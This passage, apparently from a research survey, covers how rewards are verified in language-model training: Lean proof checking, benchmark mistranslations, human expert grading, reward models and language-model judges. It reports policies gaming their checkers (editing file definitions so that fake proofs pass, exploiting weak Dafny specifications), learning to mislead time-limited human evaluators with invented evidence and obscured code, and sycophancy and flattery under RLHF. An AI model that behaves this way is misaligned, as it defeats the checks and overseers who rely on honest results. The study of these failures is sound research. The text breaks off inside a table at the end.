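Another remedy is to divide a theorem into smaller claims, or lemmas, and prove them separately. Ren and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, reasoned about the theorem in ordinary language and wrote an outline of the proof in Lean, with a placeholder after each intermediate claim.
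2. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters attempted each claim, using the earlier ones as assumptions.
3. If it proved all of them, a program joined the pieces into a complete proof.

This produced proofs of theorems that the small prover had failed to prove in one go. Ren and colleagues collected only a few hundred of these proofs and trained their main model to imitate them before reinforcement learning began. They also used the intermediate claims as separate training problems.

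During reinforcement learning, the model often planned one set of lemmas and then wrote a proof with a different structure. Early in training, Ren and colleagues therefore added a penalty for leaving out any of the planned lemmas. They report that this raised accuracy, especially on theorems that take many steps. The penalty did not depend on whether the proof was valid, so even here the reward included more than the result of Lean's check.

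The Seed-Prover team trained a separate model to write the outlines, which raises a difficulty for the verifier. Lean can confirm that the lemmas in an outline would together imply the theorem, but it can't tell whether they are true while their proofs are missing, or whether they are any easier to prove. An outline could pass by restating the theorem as one of its own lemmas. The reward for an outline therefore combines Lean with a judge:

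$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N \ge 3,\; S_{\text{Lean}} \ge 0 \text{ and } S_{\text{judge}} \ge 0.7 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $N$ is the number of lemmas, $S_{\text{Lean}}$ is Lean's score for the outline, and $S_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's score for the outline's quality, including how much easier the lemmas are than the theorem. Before this model scores the outline, another language model tries to prove or refute each lemma in ordinary language. If it finds any lemma false, $S_{\text{judge}}$ is −1. The team found this more efficient than searching for a disproof in Lean.

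#### Using the compiler's messages

When a proof fails, Lean reports where it failed and what remained to prove at that point. A reward of 0 discards this information. Ji and colleagues used it by letting the model read the message and revise its proof within the same attempt. They excluded the message's tokens from the weight update because the model hadn't written them. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, their training raised the share of problems solved within 128 attempts by 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.0 for another.

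They also tried to turn the details of Lean's feedback into a finer-grained reward, but this did not help. It is unclear what partial credit for a proof should measure. A proof that compiles up to its last line may be nearly finished, or that line may contain all the difficulty.

Models can also learn to read error messages by imitation. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) took 39,492 working proofs and made about 260,000 broken versions of them, for example by swapping one theorem for a similar one. They trained models to restore the original from the broken proof and Lean's message. Training raised the share of unseen broken proofs that a general model with 4 billion parameters repaired on the first try from 1.1% to 27.4%, about the same as a specialised prover eight times its size.

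Error messages may matter less for a model that is already good at Lean and has many attempts. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes a search that uses only the number of proofs that compile and a language model's judgment of each proposed step. The prover receives no error messages. With the same prover and nearly the same number of attempts, this search solved 87.1% of MiniF2F, compared with 86.2% for a method that does provide the messages.

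### How far the provers have come

PutnamBench contains about 660 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, stated in Lean. The scores below show how quickly systems have improved, but the table is not a ranking because the systems used very different amounts of computing on each problem.

| System | Problems solved | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April 2025) | 7.4% | 1,024 attempts |
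| AlphaProof (November 2025) | 56.1% | About 500 days on one of Google's AI chips |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (December 2025) | 87.9% | 10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover (March 2026) | 41.5% | 118 attempts |

LongCat-Flash-Prover had the highest score of any open-weight prover at its release. It solved 97.1% of MiniF2F, which leaves that benchmark little room to distinguish strong provers. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, and those problems were too new to be in its training data.

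Having to write in Lean makes proving harder, because a Lean proof must spell out what a human reader would fill in after reading "by symmetry, the other case is the same." *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives the example of DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes its proofs in ordinary language and came close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam when AlphaProof could solve little more than half of a set of problems that is easier on average.

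### When the formal statement is not the intended problem

The kernel can be perfect and the reward still wrong if the translation is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks, and one of their examples shows how small the slip can be. A problem in the collection FormalMath concerns two sets of numbers:

$$M = \{a^2 + 1\}, \qquad N = \{b^2 - 4b + 5\}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. $M$ is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. $N$ contains all of these and also 1, which comes from $b = 2$. The correct answer is therefore that $M$ is a proper subset of $N$.

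The Lean version makes the same claim with natural numbers, which cannot be negative, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. When $b$ is 1, 2 or 3, $b^2 - 4b$ should be −3, −4 or −3, but Lean computes 0 each time, and adding 5 gives 5. $N$ now contains only 5, 10, 17 and so on. The claim is false because $M$ contains 2 and $N$ no longer does. No policy can earn a reward on this problem, however good it is at mathematics, unless the verifier has a flaw.

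Other mistakes make a problem easier. Problem 6 of the 1983 Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal. Several versions of MiniF2F include only the inequality, so a policy that proves it gets full marks without finding those cases.

A translation can even make a theorem trivially true. Another FormalMath problem assumes that, for every positive whole number $n$, the terms $a_d$, taken over all divisors $d$ of $n$, add up to $2^n$. The Lean version omits the word "positive". Mathlib defines 0 as having no divisors, so for $n = 0$ the sum is 0 while $2^0$ is 1, and the assumption becomes 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a policy could prove this theorem without using any of the mathematics the problem was meant to test. If many training problems had this flaw, the policy would learn to look for contradictions in the assumptions.

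#### How common the mistakes are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search formal statements for known traps, such as a subtraction of natural numbers or a division by something that might be 0. When a program finds one, it tries to prove that the dangerous case can't arise, and reports a finding only if the proof attempt fails. The programs reported 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. For 398 of these findings, they also proved that something was wrong, for example by giving a counterexample to the theorem or showing that its assumptions contradict each other.

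Neither number is an error rate. Most findings are warnings, and many of those are harmless. Seven of the 13 versions are variants of MiniF2F, so the programs counted some problems several times. The certified cases are concentrated in a few benchmarks, with 208 of the 398 in ProverBench, which has 325 problems. The programs also miss some errors, because they can't detect a statement that is well formed and provable but expresses a different problem from the intended one.

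Mistakes like these can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified flaws by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, many of the flawed statements were weaker than intended, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

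Finding the remaining mistakes requires understanding both versions of a problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the problems it flagged had one. It is useful for deciding which statements a person should read first, but using it as an automatic filter would discard a large share of the good problems.

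#### What mistranslation does to training

The difficulty filters described above give some protection. A team that drops every statement its model never proves will also drop the false ones, and dropping the easiest statements may remove some that are trivially true. But a statement that is only somewhat weaker than intended will pass both filters.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes experiments in Dafny, a language in which a programmer writes a specification alongside a program and software checks that the program meets it. A weak specification causes the same problem as a mistranslated theorem. For instance, if it requires a sorting program only to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Tan trained models with GRPO on programming tasks with formal specifications,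 and the reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. When Tan examined the programs, much of this gain turned out to come from models exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the tasks.

Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and trained again, this time letting the model revise its work after reading the verifier's feedback. The pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks and training set-ups, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result was hacking. But the hacking Tan found came from weak specifications, not from mistakes in checking programs against them.

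The same thing happens when provers attempt open problems. The Seed-Prover team tried its system on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and found that some of its proofs established only a trivial or simplified version, because the Lean statement was wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar case in which Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved a weaker form of Erdős problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the statement until the proof was suspiciously easy. Reading a strong prover's proofs is therefore a good way to find faulty statements.

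### When the software around the kernel fails

Around the 80th step of the LongCat team's reinforcement learning run, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The team found that the policy had learned to get past the checking software without proving the theorems.

That software, which other open projects also used, checked that the code compiled without errors or placeholders and that the theorem at the end still had its original wording. But the policy could edit everything else in the file, including the definitions and settings that determine what the wording means. It could therefore change the problem without changing the theorem's text, and the kernel would check the changed version. Some of the fake proofs also relied on assumptions that the policy had added.

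The team wrote a stricter checker that parses the code and compares it with the original problem to catch forbidden additions anywhere in it. The team then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. To measure the difference, they had both versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another.

| Proofs that pass | Original reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
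|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Compilation and unchanged theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Both, and the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Of the first model's 999 proofs that passed both original checks, 713 were fake and only 286 passed the stricter check. By the original standard, that model had almost mastered its training problems. The model trained with the repaired reward scored much lower by that standard, but it produced 499 proofs that passed the stricter check. Hacking made the first model's score misleading and also took the place of learning to prove things.

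After sixteen steps of training on the repaired reward, about 29% of the second model's proofs that passed the original checks still failed the stricter one. The policy had learned the tricks behind these failures before step 80, and training takes time to make them rare again.

Bugs in Lean itself can have the same effect. Before version 4.20, an error in the part of Lean that prepares proofs for the kernel could make Lean report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs Ren and colleagues had claimed as successes for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models depended on this bug.

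Such proofs are easy to detect, because Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, and if a theorem's proof is unfinished, the list includes the placeholder. Vamshi and Yang ran this test on every compiled proof that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had written for PutnamBench. With 32 attempts per problem, they discarded 4 proofs from ordinary sampling and 11 from their own tree search. With 128 attempts, they discarded 8 and 19. They don't attribute the larger numbers to the tree search. A team that checked only for compilation would have counted all the discarded proofs as solutions.

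#### Stricter checkers

These are mostly ordinary software bugs, and the logic itself has largely held up. The Lean community has responded with a tool called comparator, which checks a finished proof against a short list of permitted axioms and rejects commands that make a proof rely on more than the kernel. For example, some commands run a calculation as compiled code and accept the result, so the proof depends on the entire compiler being correct. The Seed-Prover team notes that its Putnam proofs avoid the best-known command of this kind.

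Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the strictest available checks for training as well as for benchmarks, because they expect reinforcement learning to find any loophole that raises the reward. They also point out that comparator doesn't solve every problem. For instance, the bug in older versions of Lean operated below the commands that comparator restricts, so using an up-to-date version is still important.

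With enough care, these measures should make false positives from the software very rare, but they don't catch mistranslated statements. Comparator will still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Mistranslation also let wrong answers through in JURY-RL, where a language model did the translating.

### What formal training costs and how far it reaches

Training a model to write Lean seems to make it slightly worse at ordinary reasoning. The LongCat team compared its prover with an earlier general model from the same family on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming. The prover scored lower on six, including AIME 2025 (97.7% against 99.6%) and a similar competition (90.8% against 93.4%), and about half a point higher on the other two. The team had mixed general data into the prover's training to limit such losses, and the average loss was just under one point. The two models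 also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from the formal proofs.

A greater limitation is how much mathematics has been formalized in Lean. Competition problems need only standard knowledge, most of which is in Mathlib. A research result may depend on dozens of papers, and someone has to formalize the relevant parts of each before Lean can check a proof that uses them. Even writing the statement of a result in Lean can be a major task. Tan cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which a team of experts spent a month translating the statement of one key intermediate result. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80% of a set of advanced undergraduate and graduate course problems, but only 33% of a set at the level of doctoral exams or above. Its developers attribute the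 lower score partly to gaps in Mathlib.

In December 2025, the Seed-Prover team considered its systems still some distance from helping with open research problems. But Tan reports that Aristotle has formalized and proved Erdős problems that had been open for decades, including numbers 728 and 1026. An old open problem isn't necessarily hard, though. Seed-Prover 1.5 also solved number 728, and its developers describe the Erdős problems it solved as relatively simple mathematically.

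## What does a human expert's judgement reward?

An expert can follow an argument that no answer key covers, but can't grade attempts as fast as a training run produces them. Egashira and colleagues ran their arithmetic experiments, which are small by current standards, for 500 steps with 256 attempts per step, which makes 128,000 attempts to grade. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 21,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work.

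For comparison, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a large effort to grade proofs written by language models. The 13 judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They graded 5,062 proofs in four weeks, enough for about 20 of those 500 steps.

It might be enough for experts to score only some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested a similar approach, alternating a flawed verifier with a perfect one. When the flawed verifier alone made progress stall, using the perfect one at every tenth step mostly solved the problem. When the flawed verifier alone made the policy collapse, every tenth step was not enough, but every second step was. With an expert as the perfect verifier, scoring every tenth step would take about 2,100 hours, and scoring every second step would take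 about 10,700.

Experts do most of their work outside the training loop. They compare answers, grade them, write reference answers or list what a good answer should contain, and an automatic verifier uses this material to score every attempt. DeepSeek, for example, used experts' grades of proofs to train the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. The policy is rewarded for answers that no expert has read, so the result depends on how well the verifier extends the experts' judgement to new cases.

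### How a reward model turns rankings into scores

Ouyang and colleagues used their contractors' rankings to build the reward model for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The procedure was:

1. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt.
2. The researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.
3. A language model, modified to output a number instead of text, scored both answers in each pair.
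4. The training algorithm adjusted this model's weights to raise the score of the answer the contractor preferred, relative to the other one.

Step 4 needs a formula that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

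where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two scores. Suppose three answers score 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5. The formula predicts that people will prefer the first to the second 73% of the time, the second to the third 82% of the time, and the first to the third 92% of the time. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the contractor actually made. If the contractor preferred the first answer to the second, the penalty is 0.31. If the contractor preferred the second, it is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between their scores.

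The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. If the three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1.14, +0.16 and −1.30.

Two features of the formula affect what the policy learns. First, only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, and no particular score means "good enough". Second, the size of a difference reflects how consistently people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If 73% of people prefer $a$ to $b$, the best-fitting difference is 1, whether $a$ is slightly clearer or $b$ contains a fatal error that 27% of the readers missed.

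InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. Training with these reward models still worked well. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and on tasks such as summarisation, InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3. Part of this improvement came from an earlier training stage, in which the model learned to imitate answers people had written.

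### What happens when training pushes the score too far

As the policy finds answers that the reward model misjudges, a higher score may no longer mean better answers. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it with people takes a lot of work, because they would have to grade new answers throughout training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, much as Razin and colleagues did later. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained policies on the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score.

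The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score used for training continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the peak higher and lets the policy move further before its performance declines. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, and larger models had a smaller $\beta$.

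Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from the reference model. The penalty for drifting from the reference model had the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

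For the gold score to fall instead of just levelling off, the reward model must make errors more harmful than random noise, such as giving unusual answers high scores for bad reasons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If the errors were independent, normally distributed noise, true reward would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise on average. For instance, if the noise varied as much as the true reward, half of any increase in the score would be real.

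Later studies have found the same pattern in other settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before the policy has gone through its training data once. The pattern also occurs with verifiers that aren't reward models. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions with rubric scores peaked at 31.2% on a separate medical test around step 240, then got worse on that test while its training score climbed to 72%.

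An imperfect score doesn't always lead to a rise and fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of answer.

Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that has moved a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

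$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Increasing $K$ beyond about $\log M$ risks over-optimisation, so a policy trained on few comparisons should stop sooner. The benefit of more comparisons grows slowly, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 helps slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000.

The rule fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, although a plain logarithm of $M$ fitted almost as well. For these tests, Aouad and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt and either picked the highest-scoring one or gave more weight to high-scoring ones. They didn't train policies, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

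### When people can't fully check an answer

Human labels can be wrong, unlike the labels in the experiments with gold models, which are correct by definition. A policy trained on human labels might therefore learn to produce the kind of wrong answer that people accept.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could write and run tests. The 35 evaluators for the first task were native English speakers with experience in reading and question answering, and the 10 for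 the second were students who knew Python well. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

The reading task had two versions, each with its own reward model. One learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this kind of task, given without a time limit. The other learned from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, between chatbots' answers. Because there were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, Wen and colleagues imitated the evaluators. In a pilot, evaluators had mostly written a couple of simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

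The policies had about 7 billion parameters. In all three set-ups, training made people approve of the policy's answers more often but barely increased the share that were correct. The table shows the change in approval and the false-positive rate, measured on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | False positives before | False positives after |
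|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

Training had made the policies more persuasive. When arguing for a wrong answer, they picked out misleading passages or invented plausible evidence, and they were less likely to contradict themselves. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed all of the evaluator's tests, even though the policy had never seen them. The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

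Evaluators spent slightly more time on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a reward for answers that were actually correct, and these policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The result therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

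The result applies most directly to evaluators with limited time, because Wen and colleagues didn't test specialists who could take as long as they wanted. They suggest studying evaluators of different abilities and feedback more detailed than a yes or no. The policies trained on an imitation of human judgement rather than the evaluators' own verdicts, yet the tricks they learned also worked on the evaluators.

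A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), looked at how RLHF changes the wording of a model's answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a test as a shopping assistant, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

Experts can use language models to help check proofs. After the first few hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges a summary of each proof, with possible gaps flagged by a language model but no verdict. The judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors. Their agreement with the model's verdicts didn't change significantly, so the summaries probably didn't sway them much.

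### Rewarding agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it isn't true. Human judgements seem to be one cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data that Anthropic collected. A match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

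Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry gap between their scores is then 0.2. In an idealised version of training with a drift penalty, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{g/\lambda}$, where $g$ is the gap and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the one that agrees with the user 88% of the time.

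Evidence from real models is harder to interpret. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies were mostly observational and couldn't tell whether the reward model, the training algorithm or the combination caused the sycophancy. It therefore tries to trace the effect from the comparisons to the reward model and then to the policy. Other findings fit the idea that human preferences contribute. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. It also cites tests of 11 models, which sided with the user in 48% of moral conflicts regardless of which side the user was on.

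OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

Hired experts may be less vulnerable to flattery than users, since experts usually grade answers to someone else's question. But an expert can still prefer an answer that agrees with their own view on a disputed topic.

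### How often experts agree with each other

HealthBench contains medical conversations with model responses, which physicians judged against specific criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each response on each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in about 35% of cases.

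Other studies use measures that are harder to inflate in this way. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Macro-F1, as *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) defines it, averages a grader's performance on criteria that were met and on those that weren't. Guessing gives about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of part of HealthBench, reports both measures for a pair of physicians, and *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reports both for experts in law and finance.

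| What the experts judged | Agreement between experts | A model's agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 72.4% (reward model) |
| Medical criteria in HealthBench (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 77.5% of cases | Macro-F1 0.709 (GPT-4.1) |
| Medical criteria in Japanese (*JHealthBench-L*) | F1 0.756, kappa 0.512 | – |
| Criteria in law and finance (Akyürek and colleagues) | Macro-F1 0.813, kappa 0.589 | Macro-F1 0.802, kappa 0.605 (GPT-4.1) |
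| Correctness of proofs (Dekoninck and colleagues) | 90.4% | 90.8% (GPT-5) |

The rows use different measures, so only figures in the same row can be compared reliably. In most rows, a model agrees with an expert about as often as another expert does. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found the same for three newer models on medical and scientific criteria.

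Disagreement limits what such a test can show. Suppose that two proof judges make mistakes independently, each with probability $p$. They then give the same verdict with probability

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2$$

Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that each judge errs about 5% of the time, based on two judges agreeing on 90.4% of verdicts and assuming that their errors are independent. A verifier that was always right would therefore match a single judge about 95% of the time. A verifier that matched the judge more often than that would have to be reproducing some of the judge's mistakes.

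A verifier trained on the labels also has a limit, which depends on why the experts disagree. Random mistakes can average out over many labels, so the verifier may become more accurate than any single expert. In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and their reward models still improved with more data. Most disagreements between the proof judges came from random mistakes, where one judge had overlooked an error.

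Averaging experts' judgements doesn't correct a mistake that most of them make. If all the judges tend to overlook the same kind of gap in an answer, they agree with each other, so the estimated error rate is low and the verifier learns to accept the gap. The study by Wen and colleagues suggests that training can make answers with such gaps more common.

Experts sometimes disagree because they want different things. One physician may be more cautious than another, and there may be no single right verdict for a verifier to learn. If experts split evenly between two answers, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives both the same reward, so the policy learns nothing about which is better. If they split 70 to 30, the policy learns to favor the majority's choice.

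#### Why physicians disagree

Replacing a few unusual graders wouldn't reduce disagreement in HealthBench by much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians in how often they marked criteria as met accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels. The criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

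Missing context or ambiguous wording in a prompt more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer prompts should therefore reduce disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that these flaws explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. Part of this is arithmetic, since physicians can't disagree much about a response that nearly all of them accept. The disagreement is still a problem for training because one policy's attempts at the same prompt are often similar in quality, so their advantages depend on the comparisons that experts make least consistently.

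#### Settling disagreements

Resolving disagreements between experts can produce a more reliable label, but it takes extra work. *JHealthBench-L* settled the differences between its two physicians to produce a final verdict for each item. The physicians' F1 against these verdicts was 0.858 and 0.898, compared with 0.756 against each other. Some increase was inevitable, since the final verdicts draw on the physicians' own judgements. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, a fourth physician decided whenever the two whose labels served as the reference disagreed.

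Experts may also find it easier to agree on what to look for than on whether an answer contains it. For *PRBench*, experts wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each question, and independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. Agreement on whether answers met the criteria was more modest, with a kappa of 0.589. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they are on different scales and because it is easy to approve a sensible criterion someone else wrote. But a list of criteria still seems to leave a lot of judgement to whoever applies it.

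### What experts still do better

Experts may still be needed after they have supplied the labels, even if a model agrees with them as closely as they agree with each other. Tests of that agreement use questions and criteria that someone has already fixed, but experts can also decide that the question or the criteria are wrong.

The proof judges could mark a problem or its official solution as malformed, which removed it from the dataset. They could also call a verdict uncertain or decline to give one. InstructGPT's contractors worked out what the user probably meant and skipped prompts that were too unclear. Most automatic verifiers return a score for any input, so a policy that misreads an ambiguous question in the same way as the verifier can get the highest score. Similarly, a proof assistant can accept a proof of a theorem that was mistranslated.

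Experts can also give credit to a proof that uses an unexpected method. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges official solutions where these existed, but asked them whether the proof was correct, so a different approach could pass. However, the judges could abstain if a proof was too complex or convoluted, and an unfamiliar method is more likely to seem so. A verifier trained on experts' labels gets few examples of methods that were new to the experts, so its verdicts on them are less certain.

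Changing the criteria is perhaps the most useful thing experts can do during training. Before the main grading began, four of the proof judges tried the instructions on about 300 proofs, and the team rewrote the parts that caused confusion. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, so they asked about specific features instead, such as violent content.

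Mahmoud and colleagues warn that a rubric written before training can miss faults that appear only later. An expert who reads a sample of recent attempts can notice such a fault and add a criterion for it, or rank the new attempts so that the reward model learns to penalise it. InstructGPT's researchers could do this by collecting comparisons on the latest policy, training a new reward model and repeating the process. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the reward model's training data included few answers of the kind that training against it would produce.

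## What does a language-model judge reward?

A language-model judge can read ordinary prose as an expert can, but many copies of it can run at once, so it can grade every attempt in a training run. It can also reward persuasive mistakes. Training with such judges goes back to Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI, in which a language model compared answers against a written list of principles.

### How a judge is set up

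The judge's prompt contains the task, the attempt and grading instructions. It may also contain a reference answer. Most of the judges that Yan and colleagues tested were clearly less accurate without one.

The simplest verdict is a yes or a no. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) shows the judge a school arithmetic problem and a solution, and asks whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends on how much more probable "Yes" is than "No" as the judge's next word, so a solution gets less reward if the judge only slightly favors "Yes".

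A judge can also give a grade. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge for a whole number from 0 to 9, then averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 10%, the reward is 7.2. Two attempts whose most likely grade is 7 can therefore earn different rewards.

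Another option is to show the judge two attempts and ask which is better. An attempt's reward is then the share of the other attempts in its group that it beats. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues found that training took about six times as long with comparisons as with single grades. The average reward is also always one half, however good or bad the group is, so the researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy with a fixed model, GPT-4o.

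Finally, a judge can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasoning first. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes immediate verdicts as badly overconfident and sensitive to the order of the options, and long critiques as using a large share of the compute in each training step. In one of Liu and colleagues' set-ups, the judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per grade. They used 32 GPUs for their reasoning judges and another 32 to train the policy, and 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours.

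### When the judge has no reference answer

A judge without a reference answer can mistake a plausible solution for a correct one. Wang measured how this affects training on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, using two small policies and judges of several sizes. The table shows the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and three judges from the same family, on 200 problems kept out of training. The policy solved 33% of them at the start of training.

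| Judge | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after 150 steps | Answers correct after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
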